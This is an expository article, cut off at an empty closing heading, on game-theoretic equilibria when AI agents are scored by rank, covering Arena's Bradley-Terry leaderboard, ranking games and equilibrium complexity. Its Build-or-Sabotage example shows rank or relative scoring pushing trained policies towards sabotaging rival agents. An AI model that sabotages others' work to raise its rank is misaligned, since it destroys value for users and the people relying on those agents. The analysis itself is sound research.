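# Equilibria and learning when AI agents are scored by rank

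## Absolute score, relative payoff and rank

Rank scoring means training or judging agents by their place in an order, whatever their absolute scores. Sports leagues and much of AI evaluation work this way. On Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models, users see two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the one they prefer. A statistical model then turns the votes into a ranked list. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) announced a dataset of 100,000 votes. By 21 August 2026, the main text leaderboard covered 394 models and used more than 7.9 million votes, according to an Iranian news report, Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026). A model climbs this list by winning comparisons, and the calculation includes no measure of answer quality that is independent of other models.

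Goldberg, Goldberg and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking Games that have Competitiveness-based Strategies*, trace one large body of economic research to Lazear and Rosen, who compared prizes for rank with piece rates as ways to motivate workers. The same comparison matters for AI agents because changing the scoring rule can change which action is best and which outcomes are stable, even if the task stays the same.

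### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) uses the term "game-frame" for the players, their actions and the outcomes. Adding the players' preferences over those outcomes turns the game-frame into a game.

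In the textbook's example, Sarah and Steven each choose to Split or Steal a pot of $100,000. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. If Sarah wants only money for herself, Steal never does worse than Split and sometimes does better. If she is fair-minded and wishes Steven well, Split is better for her whatever he does. The possible money outcomes are the same in both cases, but her preferences change the game and the sensible choice. For an AI agent, the scoring rule can play the part of Sarah's preferences, provided the agent's objective (what it actually pursues) matches the rule. The basic theory assumes this match, which is a large assumption.

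A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff available against given actions by the others. An action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. It weakly dominates another if it never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one. A strictly dominant action strictly dominates every alternative, so a player who has one doesn't need to predict what the others will do.

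Most games lack this property, so game theorists use the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the others'. In a pure equilibrium, no player randomizes. An equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by changing its action, and weak otherwise. In a weak equilibrium, at least one player could switch to another action and get the same payoff.

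Some games have no pure equilibrium. Goldberg and colleagues give a small example in which a strong player and a weak player compete for a single prize worth 1. Each can coast or try hard, and trying hard reduces a player's payoff by 1/2. The strong player scores 3 by coasting and 5 by trying hard, while the weak player scores 2 and 4, so the weak player wins only by trying hard while the strong player coasts. If both coast, the weak player gains by trying hard. The strong player then gains by trying hard too, after which the weak player does better to coast, and then so does the strong player. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that players randomize, and each coasts or tries hard with probability 1/2. The strong player's average payoff is then 1/2 and the weak player's is 0. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may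 randomize.

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to zero at every outcome. In a constant-sum game, they add up to some other fixed number, and subtracting a constant from each payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's best response. All equilibria of a two-player constant-sum game give a player the same expected payoff, as the lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explain, and an algorithm can find an equilibrium quickly. These guarantees don't extend to games with three or more players. Von Neumann and Morgenstern noticed that any game can be made constant-sum by adding a dummy player who has one action and absorbs whatever the others gain or lose, so we learn little about a larger game from knowing that it is constant-sum.

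### Four scoring rules

An agent's absolute score is what it achieves on a task, measured without reference to other agents: tests passed, say, or profit earned.

Its relative payoff is its absolute score minus its rival's, or minus the average of its rivals' scores. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, write this for two players as

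Δ(x, y) = π(x, y) − π(y, x),

where π(x, y) is the absolute payoff to a player who chooses x against a rival who chooses y. Swapping the players flips the sign, so Δ(x, y) = −Δ(y, x), and the two relative payoffs always add up to zero. This holds however much common interest the original game contained. Subtracting the rivals' average has the same effect in a larger group: each score enters the grand total once with a plus sign and, spread across the other players, once with a minus sign.

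A win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons an agent wins, or its probability of winning one. The margin of each win or loss does not affect it.

A rank payoff depends only on the agent's place in the final order. In *Ranking Games*, Brandt, Fischer and colleagues (2008) set the payoff at 1 for first place and 0 for last, and require only that a better place never has a lower payoff than a worse one. Players can therefore value the middle places differently. If only first place has a positive payoff, a player's expected payoff is its probability of winning. If every place but the last has a payoff of 1, the game resembles a round of musical chairs. With two players the payoffs always add up to 1, but with three the total can vary between outcomes because the players may value second place differently.

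With only two agents, win rate and rank payoff are equivalent. With more agents, they can differ. If four agents compete and only first place earns a prize, an agent that always finishes second beats two of its three rivals every time, for a win rate of 67%, but never gets the prize. An agent that finishes first half the time and last half the time has a win rate of only 50%, but gets the prize half the time.

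Scoring by rank requires a rule for ties. Brandt and colleagues exclude them, so every outcome is a strict order. Goldberg and colleagues mostly let tied players share the prizes they would have received if the tie had been broken. They note that university league tables must list institutions in strict order, and that the publisher often breaks ties alphabetically.

### Build or Sabotage

Two agents each choose to Build or Sabotage. If both build, each scores 10. If only one sabotages, it scores 8 and the other scores 2. If both sabotage, each scores 1. The table shows one agent's payoff under each rule, with a win worth 1 and a tie worth 1/2 in the last column.

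| Agent's action | Rival's action | Absolute score | Rival's absolute score | Relative payoff | Rank payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Build | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Sabotage | Build | 8 | 2 | +6 | 1 |
| Build | Sabotage | 2 | 8 | −6 | 0 |
| Sabotage | Sabotage | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Under absolute score, an agent gets 10 for building and 8 for sabotaging if its rival builds, and 2 for building and 1 for sabotaging if its rival sabotages. Building is strictly dominant, so both agents build and score 20 in total. Each agent's own interest matches the joint interest, so there is no dilemma.

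When the agents are scored by relative payoff, sabotage is strictly dominant. Against a builder, sabotage gives +6 and building gives 0. Against a saboteur, sabotage gives 0 and building gives −6. Sabotage is also strictly dominant under rank payoff, because it turns a tie into a win against a builder and a loss into a tie against a saboteur. Under either rule, both agents sabotage and their total absolute score falls from 20 to 2, even though the task, the actions and the agents' abilities are the same.

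The second row shows why. An agent that sabotages a builder gives up 2 points to lower its rival's score by 8. Its absolute score falls by 2, but its relative payoff rises by 6 because that measure also includes the rival's loss.

The size of the joint reward makes no difference. If building together brought each agent ten million points instead of 10, the relative and rank payoffs in that row would still be 0 and 1/2, and Sabotage would still dominate.

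If a fixed rule awarded every tie to agent 1, Sabotage would be only weakly dominant, because agent 1 would beat a builder whichever action it took, and agent 2 would lose to a saboteur whichever action it took.

Duersch and colleagues publish a similar example. If both players choose A, each gets 4, and if both choose B, each gets nothing. If they choose differently, the A player gets 1 and the B player gets 2. Under absolute payoff, A is strictly dominant, and both players choosing it gives the best joint result. Under relative payoff, both players choose B.

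Familiar theorems can fail for the same reason. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Vickrey proved that a bidder who cares only about its own gain can never do better than to bid what the object is worth to it. *Game Theory* notes that this result fails for a spiteful bidder, who wants a winning rival to pay as much as possible. Suppose the object is worth $30 million to the spiteful bidder and the rival is about to bid $50 million. If the spiteful bidder bids $40 million instead of $30 million, it still loses and pays nothing, but the rival pays an extra $10 million.

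### Where relative payoff and rank disagree

Relative payoff and rank payoff differ when outcomes involve risk. They agree in Build or Sabotage because there is no chance involved and the only question is who ends up ahead.

Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option X puts it 1 point ahead of its rival with probability 0.9 and 50 points behind with probability 0.1. Option Y puts it 10 points ahead or 1 point behind, each with probability 0.5.

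| Option | Expected relative payoff | Probability of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1 | 0.9 |
| Y | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = +4.5 | 0.5 |

A rank-scored agent takes X, while an agent with a relative payoff takes Y. They choose differently only because the 50-point collapse is no worse for the rank-scored agent than losing by a single point.

The leads that X and Y produce don't determine which has the higher absolute score, because an agent can gain a lead by scoring points itself or by lowering the rival's score. If the rival's score is fixed at 50, X yields 51 or 0 points, for an average of 45.9, and Y yields 60 or 49, for an average of 54.5. Absolute score then favours Y, as relative payoff does.

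If an agent cannot affect its rival's score, its expected relative payoff is its expected absolute score minus a constant, so the same action maximizes both. A different action may still maximize its expected rank payoff, because that payoff does not depend on the size of the lead.

### From pairwise wins to an order

Arena's leaderboard has to turn a heap of separate votes into one list. Raw win rates would be a poor way to do it, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena uses Bradley-Terry ratings, which are strength estimates fitted to pairwise wins and losses. Each model i gets a strength β_i, and the predicted probability that i beats j is

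P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_i − β_j)).

*VisionArena* (2024), which applies the method to models that handle images, uses logistic regression to find the strengths that best predict the recorded votes. The leaderboard ranks the models by strength. Suppose model A beats model B three times for every loss, and B beats C twice for every loss. The formula multiplies these odds, so A should beat C six times for every loss, or about 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

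The Elo system, devised for chess, uses the same kind of win-probability curve but updates ratings after each game. The winner gains points and the loser drops them, with a bigger shift when the result is a surprise. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that a running update can follow players whose strength changes but never settles, while a fit to all the votes at once settles on the true strengths if fixed true strengths exist. Arena began with Elo and later switched to Bradley-Terry. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) judges Bradley-Terry more robust but stresses that it works well only under several assumptions.

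The formula assumes that a single number per model can explain every match-up. If A beat B 60% of the time, B beat C 60% of the time and C beat A 60% of the time, with equal numbers of votes for each pair, the fit would give all three models the same rating, even though no two of them are evenly matched.

A rating of 1500 has meaning only relative to other models' ratings. Adding 100 points to every model would leave every prediction unchanged, and Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes the score as a product of match-ups against the other models in the pool. Predictions depend on the gaps between ratings, which are small near the top. In the last full week of November 2026, the leading model on Arena's overall list had 1527 points, the runner-up 1520 and the tenth model 1501, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). On the chess scale, the leader's 26-point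 lead over the tenth model means winning about 54% of comparisons, and its 7-point lead over the runner-up means winning about 51%. The margins of error on the top two scores (10 points and 5 points) are wide enough that IT之家 would count them as tied. Rank payoff magnifies such differences, because it puts nine places between the first and tenth models even though a voter would find them hard to tell apart.

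### Who is the player?

The word "agent" can hide three different players, each with its own actions and its own payoff.

An AI agent may mean a system acting in one episode, such as a chatbot answering one request on Arena. Its actions are the words it writes, and its payoff is whatever the rule awards for that exchange. The two chatbots write separately, so neither can spoil the other's answer and Sabotage is unavailable. The same answer would be best under relative payoff and absolute score here, though a rule that counts only wins could still favour a gamble like option X.

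It may instead mean a policy in training. A policy is the rule, stored in a model's parameters, that maps what the system observes to what it does. The "action" is now the entire policy, which the training algorithm selects by adjusting the parameters over many episodes towards whatever earned a higher score. This process doesn't require any reasoning about rivals. If an algorithm trains a policy on Build or Sabotage and rewards wins, sabotage earns more than building against either kind of opponent, and that alone is enough to push the policy towards sabotage. How far a real policy moves depends on the algorithm and on what the other policies are learning at the same time, which an equilibrium calculation leaves out.

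Finally, it may mean a developer entering models on a leaderboard. The developer decides what to train, when to release it and which version to submit. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request) and test several unreleased variants before making one public. The developer's payoff may include its leaderboard rank, as well as revenue and costs that leaderboards don't record.

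Results about one of these players don't automatically apply to another. Two companies can compete for first place while both train their models only on absolute scores, with no rival model in the training. Conversely, a company with no interest in leaderboards might train a policy by playing it against copies of itself and rewarding only wins. Showing that Sabotage is the dominant action in a game between developers would not establish whether either company's chatbot ever does anything other than try to answer the question.

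## Why pure equilibria are fragile when only rank counts

If a tie in Build or Sabotage pays each agent half a win, both agents sabotage, and either would do worse by switching. Without ties, no pure equilibrium is stable in this way. *On Strictly Competitive Multi-Player Games* (Brandt, Fischer and Shoham, 2006) defines ranking games, in which every outcome is a strict order of the players and each player cares only about its own place. A ranking game can have a pure equilibrium, but in any such equilibrium at least one player could switch actions without doing worse.

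### Ranking games

A ranking game has n players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that assigns one ranking of all the players to every combination of actions. Each player has a rank payoff vector (p_1, p_2, …, p_n), where p_k is the player's payoff for finishing in place k and 1 = p_1 ≥ p_2 ≥ … ≥ p_n = 0.

With three players, first place is worth 1 and last place is worth 0, so only the value of second place can vary. A coin toss between first and last is worth 0.5, so a player with the vector (1, 0.7, 0) would rather finish second for certain, while a player with (1, 0.3, 0) would rather toss the coin. Every player's vector is (1, 0, …, 0) in a single-winner game and (1, …, 1, 0) in a single-loser game.

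The definition allows any rule for turning actions into rankings, even one under which working harder doesn't improve a player's rank.

### A show of hands

Brandt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a parlour game in which only winning counts. Alice, Bob and Charlie simultaneously decide whether to raise a hand. Alice wins if the number of raised hands is odd, Bob wins if it is two, and Charlie wins if it is zero. The table lists all eight combinations.

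| Hands raised | Winner | Who could win by switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | Charlie | Alice |
| Alice | Alice | Bob |
| Bob | Alice | Nobody |
| Charlie | Alice | Bob or Charlie |
| Alice and Bob | Bob | Alice |
| Alice and Charlie | Bob | Alice |
| Bob and Charlie | Bob | Alice |
| All three | Alice | Bob |

In the only pure equilibrium, Bob alone raises his hand and Alice wins. Bob can't win by lowering his hand, because Charlie wins when no hand is up. Charlie can't win by raising his, because Bob wins when two hands are up. But both are already losing, so either could switch without doing worse, and Alice would then lose.

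To play her part in the pure equilibrium, Alice has to believe that Bob will raise his hand and Charlie won't. She can reach this belief through iterated weak dominance, in which players discard weakly dominated actions one after another. Charlie can win only if no hand is up, so raising his own never helps him and sometimes hurts. If Charlie therefore keeps his hand down, Bob can win only by raising his hand at the same time as Alice, so raising it never hurts Bob and sometimes helps. Alice can work this out and keep her hand down, which produces the pure equilibrium. Brandt and colleagues argue that nothing in the description of the game supports Alice's belief, but that goes too far for this particular game.

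So Bob and Charlie do have a reason to play their parts, but it matters only if someone else makes a mistake. Suppose Charlie's hand stays down and Alice raises hers by mistake one time in a hundred. Bob then wins one game in a hundred by raising his hand and none by lowering it. An incentive that small is easy to outweigh, and it is zero if Alice never makes a mistake.

### Someone has to finish last

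The trouble in the show of hands is common to all ranking games:

1. Every outcome is a strict order, so some player finishes last.
2. Last place pays 0, and no place pays less.
3. Payoffs depend only on place, so no action has a cost of its own.
4. The player in last place therefore can't lower its payoff by switching to another action.
5. In an equilibrium it can't raise its payoff by switching either, so all its actions pay exactly 0.

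A pure equilibrium of a ranking game is therefore always weak, as long as the last-ranked player has at least two actions. In a single-winner game, the same reasoning applies to everyone except the winner, so in a pure equilibrium with ten players, nine would get the same payoff whichever action they switched to. In a single-loser game, it applies only to the loser, and the others may well do worse by switching.

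A ranking game therefore has no strict equilibria at all, because every strict equilibrium is pure. A player who randomizes in equilibrium must get the same expected payoff from each action it uses, so it could switch among them without lowering its expected payoff.

With two players, the loser's indifference is harmless. If the loser in a pure equilibrium can't win by switching, the winner's action must beat everything the loser could do. With three or more players, someone who can't win may still decide which of the others does. For example, Bob and Charlie may both be unable to win by switching, but each can switch to an action that makes the other win.

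The weakness also depends on payoffs being exactly equal. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) proves that any pure equilibrium of any game can be made strict by an arbitrarily small change in payoffs (it states the result for quasi-strict equilibria, which are the same as strict ones when nobody randomizes). In the show of hands, adding 0.001 to Bob's payoff for raising his hand and to Charlie's for keeping his down would be enough. But if raising a hand instead reduces each player's payoff by 0.001, Bob lowers his, and the game has no pure equilibrium. An analyst who knew the payoffs only to two decimal places couldn't tell these games apart.

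### Quasi-strict equilibria

In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi proposed quasi-strict equilibrium, a more demanding kind of Nash equilibrium in which every player gives positive probability to all of its best responses. Any action a player leaves unused would then be strictly worse for it. A player who doesn't randomize can meet this condition only if it has a single best response. A pure quasi-strict equilibrium is therefore a strict equilibrium, as *Survival of the strictest* (2021) notes, and no ranking game has one.

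*On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2026) starts from Harsanyi's proof that in almost all games every equilibrium meets the extra condition, and so is quasi-strict. "Almost all" means that if every payoff were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of getting an exception would be zero. Every ranking game with a pure equilibrium is an exception. Payoffs in a ranking game take only a few values, one for each place, so many of them are exactly equal.

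The show of hands does have a quasi-strict equilibrium in which players randomize. Bob always raises his hand, while Alice and Charlie each raise theirs with probability 1/2. Bob wins when exactly one of the others joins him, which happens half the time. If he kept his hand down, he would win only when both of them raised theirs, which happens a quarter of the time, so raising it is strictly better for him. Alice wins half the time whichever action she takes.

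Charlie still has no such reason. He never wins in this equilibrium, whatever he does, and the equilibrium requires him to raise his hand half the time even though raising it can never make him win. If he raised it only a quarter of the time, he would lose nothing, but Alice would do better to always keep her hand down. Quasi-strictness rules out indifference between the actions a player uses and the ones they don't, but not among the actions they mix.

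With three players, a quasi-strict equilibrium may not exist either. Brandt and colleagues found a single-winner game without one. The table shows that game's winner for each combination of actions.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Winner if player 3 plays c1 | Winner if player 3 plays c2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | b1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
| a1 | b2 | Player 1 | Player 1 |
| a2 | b1 | Player 1 | Player 1 |
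| a2 | b2 | Player 2 | Player 1 |

In every equilibrium, player 3 loses whichever action it takes. It can win only by playing c2 against a1 and b1. If a1 and b1 came up together with positive probability, player 3 would always play c2. But against c2, player 1 always wins with a2 and sometimes loses with a1, so it would never play a1, and a1 and b1 could not come up together.

c1 and c2 are equally useless to player 3, so quasi-strictness requires it to use both. Then if player 1 never plays a1, player 2 can win only with b2, but player 1 does better with a1 against b2. If player 2 never plays b1, player 1 does best with a1, but player 2 does better with b1 against a1. No quasi-strict equilibrium is possible. The game still has ordinary equilibria, and in all of them player 3 plays c2 and player 1 always wins.

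The problem can't arise with two players, because every two-player game has a quasi-strict equilibrium. Henk Norde proved this in 1999, and Hansen and Nie give a simpler proof.

A weaker requirement is an equilibrium in which at least one player randomizes. Brandt and colleagues proved that three classes of games always have one. Two-player ranking games do because, in any pure equilibrium, the winner's action beats every action the loser could choose, so the loser can randomize without doing worse.

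A single-winner game of any size has no pure equilibrium if at least two players can each guarantee themselves some chance of winning, whatever the others do. Each of these players must then win with positive probability in every equilibrium, but in a pure equilibrium only one player ever wins.

The remaining class is single-winner games with three players and two actions each. Suppose player 1 wins in a pure equilibrium and would lose by switching. If player 2 instead randomizes evenly between its two actions, player 1 still has no reason to switch, and player 2 loses either way. Player 3 could gain by switching only if it wins when both it and player 2 switch from their original actions. If player 3 randomizes instead of player 2, the same reasoning shows that only player 2 could gain by switching, and only if it wins at that same combination. Players 2 and 3 can't both win there, so at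 least one of the two arrangements is an equilibrium. A longer check covers pure equilibria in which player 1 would still win after switching.

Brandt and colleagues conjecture that every single-winner game has at least one non-pure equilibrium. They also describe how to build a five-player ranking game whose equilibria are all pure, so the conjecture can't extend to all ranking games.

### Ties, chance and the cost of effort

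The argument that every pure equilibrium is weak works only if some agent ranks last. In Build or Sabotage with shared ties, the agents tie when both sabotage, so neither ranks last. Each gets 1/2 and would get 0 by switching to building, so the equilibrium is strict.

If a fixed rule awards every tie to agent 1 instead, agent 2 loses whenever agent 1 sabotages, so its payoff is then 0 whether it sabotages or builds. The equilibrium in which both sabotage is therefore weak again, and the game gains a second pure equilibrium, in which agent 1 sabotages and agent 2 builds. The two agents' absolute scores add up to 2 in the first equilibrium and 10 in the second, and agent 2's choice determines which occurs.

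Breaking ties with a fair coin has the same effect as sharing them. One agent finishes last each time, but neither knows in advance which it will be, so each expects 1/2 and would lose by building. A strict order therefore makes an equilibrium weak only if the players' actions alone determine who comes last.

In many real contests, chance plays a larger part. Goldberg and colleagues mention the economist Gordon Tullock's model, in which a player's probability of winning equals its share of the total effort. A player who supplies a quarter of the effort wins a quarter of the time and would win less often with less effort. Arena's votes are noisy too. Even if only first place mattered, a developer whose model was within the margin of error of the leader would have some chance of taking the lead, and could lose that chance by submitting a worse model.

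Costs undermine a different step, that the last player has nothing to lose. This holds in a ranking game because actions are free. In the contests that Goldberg and colleagues study, a player's payoff is its prize minus the cost of its effort, so a loser can raise its payoff by giving up and lower it by trying. The table shows their example with a strong player and a weak player, where the prize is 1 and trying hard costs 1/2. Each cell gives the strong player's payoff first.

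| | Weak player coasts | Weak player tries hard |
|---|---|---|
| Strong player coasts | 1, 0 | 0, 1/2 |
| Strong player tries hard | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, −1/2 |

In every cell, one of the players gains by switching, so the only equilibrium is mixed, and each player must be indifferent between its two actions. Trying hard gives the strong player 1/2 for certain. Coasting gives it 1 if the weak player coasts and 0 otherwise, which averages 1/2 only if the weak player coasts half the time. Coasting gives the weak player 0. Trying hard gives it 1/2 if the strong player coasts and −1/2 otherwise, which averages 0 only if the strong player coasts half the time.

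The strong player therefore wins with probability 3/4, and each player spends an average of 1/4 on effort. Their expected payoffs are 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 for the strong player and 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 for the weak one.

The weak player's zero payoff is an instance of a general result. Goldberg and colleagues proved that if there is a single prize, ties are impossible and every level of effort costs less than the prize is worth, then only the player capable of the highest score has a positive expected payoff in equilibrium. The lowest score that one player ever uses is higher than the lowest score that any other player uses. Each of the others is certain to lose when it uses its own lowest score, so that action's expected payoff can't exceed 0. All the actions that a player mixes must have the same expected payoff, and every player can guarantee at least 0 by choosing a free action, so the others' expected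 payoffs are exactly 0.

If trying hard lowers a player's payoff by c instead of 1/2, with c between 0 and 1, then by the same calculation the strong player tries hard with probability 1 − c and the weak player with probability c. When c is 0.01, the strong player tries hard 99% of the time and the weak player 1% of the time. This is very nearly a pure outcome, but the pure outcome itself is not an equilibrium, because if the weak player never tried hard, the strong player would stop trying hard too. When c is 0, the contest becomes an ordinary ranking game. It is then a pure equilibrium for the strong player to try hard and the weak player not to, though the weak player would do equally well by trying hard.

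Costs don't always destroy a pure equilibrium. Suppose the strong player were so much better that it beat the weak player even when coasting. Both would coast, and the equilibrium would be strict, because trying would lower the weak player's payoff by 1/2. A cost removes the loser's indifference, and whether that helps or hurts stability depends on which action the cost discourages.

Splitting prizes among tied players can restore pure equilibria even when effort is costly. Goldberg and colleagues proved that a pure equilibrium always exists if every player chooses between the same two scores and tied players share the prizes, for any number of players and prizes and whatever each player's costs. For example, with two players, a prize of 1 and an effort cost of 0.3, both try hard in equilibrium. Each gets 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and would get 0 by coasting while the other tries hard.

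*Coordination Mechanisms with Rank-Based Utilities* (2025) examines scheduling games in which players share machines and care about finishing their jobs before the other players, not about how early they finish. Some of these games have no pure equilibrium.

### Playing safe

If the other players have no reason to play their equilibrium strategies, a player may prefer not to rely on them. A player's security level is the highest expected payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do, and a maximin strategy is one that guarantees this payoff.

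Alice's security level in the show of hands is 0.5. With her hand down, she wins if exactly one of the others raises a hand. With her hand up, she wins if both do or neither does. So whatever Bob and Charlie do, exactly one of her two actions wins. If she chooses by tossing a coin they can't see, she wins with probability 1/2, even if they plot against her. Bob and Charlie can't guarantee themselves any chance of winning, because Bob loses whenever the other two keep their hands down, and Charlie loses whenever either of the others raises a hand.

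Brandt, Fischer and colleagues, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Strictly Competitive Multiagent Scenarios*, measure what a player might give up by playing safe. They define the price of cautiousness as the player's payoff in its worst Nash equilibrium divided by its security level, where that level is positive. For Alice the ratio is 1, because the quasi-strict equilibrium gives her 0.5, the same as her security level. The coin halves her chance of winning compared with the pure equilibrium, in which she always wins.

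In two-player ranking games, the ratio of a player's equilibrium payoff to the payoff it can guarantee itself is always 1. With three or more players, the ratio has no upper limit, as another example from Brandt and colleagues shows. Player 1 values second place at a small amount ε. If player 3 takes its first action, players 1 and 2 play a matching game that each wins half the time. If player 3 takes its second action, player 1 finishes second whatever it does. In the only equilibrium, player 3 takes the first action and player 1 gets 0.5. But player 3 could take the second action, so player 1 can guarantee itself no more than ε. The ratio is therefore 0.5/ε, which is 50 when ε is 0.01 and grows without limit as ε shrinks.

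The price of cautiousness is bounded if every rank has a payoff of either 0 or 1, as in single-winner and single-loser games. Suppose a player has k actions and a positive security level. Whatever the others do, at least one of its actions must give 1, since otherwise they could keep its payoff at 0. The player can therefore guarantee at least 1/k by choosing among its actions with equal probability. No equilibrium gives more than 1, so the price of cautiousness is at most k. The game without a quasi-strict equilibrium reaches this bound: player 1 has two actions and a security level of 1/2, and it wins for certain in every equilibrium. If the comparison is instead with the worst quasi-strict equilibrium of a single-winner game, where one exists, the bound falls to k − 1. A player with two actions then loses nothing by playing safe, as in Alice's case.

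This is reassuring only if k is small. A player with 1,000 actions may be able to guarantee itself only a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning, and an AI agent choosing among possible answers has far more options. Many players, like Bob and Charlie, have a security level of zero, so they get no protection.

A mediator can sometimes give the losers a reason not to deviate. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted mediator picks a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player which action to take, and no player gains by disobeying. Brandt and colleagues give one for the show of hands. The mediator chooses with equal probability among four combinations: no hands, Alice's hand alone, Bob's hand alone, and Alice's and Charlie's hands together. Alice then wins half the time, and the other two each win a quarter of the time. When the mediator tells Charlie to keep his hand down, he wins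 one time in three if he complies and never if he disobeys. He is still indifferent when told to raise it. Exactly one player wins each time, so the mediator can only redistribute the chances of winning. In some games where players value the places differently, a mediator can also raise the total payoff.

### How hard equilibria are to find

Playing or predicting an equilibrium requires finding one. In a two-player ranking game, linear programming can do this in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. For three or more players, Brandt and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every possible choice of rank payoffs.

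PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. In its defining problem, you are given the start of one path in an enormous network of one-way paths and must find another place where a path starts or ends. PPAD-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

The proof turns two-player games into three-player ranking games. Abbott, Kane and Valiant had already shown how to convert any two-player game with rational payoffs into one whose payoffs are all 0 or 1, so that an equilibrium of the new game yields an equilibrium of the old one. If both players get 1 at some outcome, that outcome is an equilibrium and the game is easy to solve. Otherwise, the proof adds a third player with only one action. It ranks player 1 first where player 1 got 1, player 2 first where player 2 got 1, and the new player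 first where both got 0. For players 1 and 2, this single-winner game has the same incentives as the 0/1 game. A fast method for solving three-player ranking games would therefore solve every two-player game quickly, including games unrelated to rank. Other rank payoffs need small adjustments, and in single-loser games the third player needs two actions.

With three players, equilibrium probabilities can also be irrational. In a single-winner game that Brandt, Fischer and Shoham published in 2006, each player has two actions and every payoff is 0 or 1. In one equilibrium, all three players randomize according to the golden ratio, with probabilities of about 0.38 and 0.62.

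Pure equilibria are easy to find if the whole payoff table is available, because one can check every cell. But the table grows quickly with the number of players, and 30 players with two actions each have more than a billion combinations. If the game is instead given as a short program that computes the ranking from the players' actions, deciding whether it has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for all such games would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

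Brandt and colleagues prove this with a game built from a logical formula. Each of m players sets one of the formula's variables to true or false, and two more players, x and y, compete for first place. If the formula is true, x finishes first and y last whatever x and y do. If it is false, either of them can swap their places by changing its own action, so whichever is last always wants to switch. The other players' places never change. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly if some assignment makes the formula true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-complete problem. Deciding whether iterated weak dominance solves a ranking game, as it does the show of hands, is also NP-complete with three or more players.

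Hansen and Nie proved that finding a quasi-strict equilibrium in a two-player game is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding any equilibrium. With three or more players, deciding whether one exists is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. These results are for games in general, and the two-player result doesn't apply to two-player ranking games because they are constant-sum.

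All these results concern the worst case, meaning that no known method is fast on every game. They don't show that a particular game is hard, or that players who adjust their behaviour over time will fail to reach an equilibrium. Rank scoring doesn't create the difficulty, because general two-player games already have it. But the restricted payoffs of ranking games don't remove it when there are three or more players.

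Typical games can be much easier to solve than the worst ones. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game in expected polynomial time* (2025) gives an algorithm that is fast on average for two-player games with random payoffs of 0 and 1, the kind the three-player proof starts from. Simple-looking games can still be hard. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) proves PPAD-hardness even for payoff tables with very few winning entries.

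The results also don't establish exactly how long the worst cases take. Claims that NP-complete problems need exponential time often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which an OpenAI model refuted in October 2026. Its algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, according to Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*. That is less than exponential but far more than polynomial. Neither PPAD-hardness nor NP-completeness depends on the hypothesis, so the results for ranking games still hold.

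Correlated equilibria and maximin strategies are easier to compute, at least when the payoff table is written out in full. This advantage can disappear when the game is described more compactly. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) proves that finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete in polytope games, where linear inequalities define each player's options.

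How hard it is to find an equilibrium depends largely on how actions determine rankings. The hardness proof for ranking games relies on being able to assign any ranking to any combination of actions. Goldberg and colleagues study contests in which more effort always means a higher score, and they found fast algorithms for several cases, including two players who can't tie. But equilibria can be hard to find even when the rules are orderly. In Colonel Blotto games, players divide a budget among several battlefields and the highest bidder takes each one. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (2026) shows that if tied bidders share a battlefield's value, finding even a good approximation to an equilibrium is PPAD-hard with only five players.

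One of Goldberg and colleagues' fast algorithms works for any number of players, provided that ties are impossible and each step up the ranking is worth the same amount. Climbing one place means beating one more rival, so these prizes are equivalent to scoring players by win rate. The contest then splits into a two-player contest for each pair, and the algorithm can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. A single prize for first place doesn't split up this way, because whether a player wins it depends on all its rivals at once.

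## In what sense stable outcomes are wasteful

When both agents in Build or Sabotage sabotage instead of building, their total absolute score falls from 20 to 2, but their rank payoffs still add up to 1. Whether the stable outcome is wasteful therefore depends on what we count. We could count the players' satisfaction with their places, the resources they use to get those places, or the effect on outsiders, such as people who use the agents' work. An outcome can be bad by one of these measures and good by another. For example, two developers that spend heavily to overtake each other may end up in the same places with less money, while their users get better models.

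### Satisfaction with places

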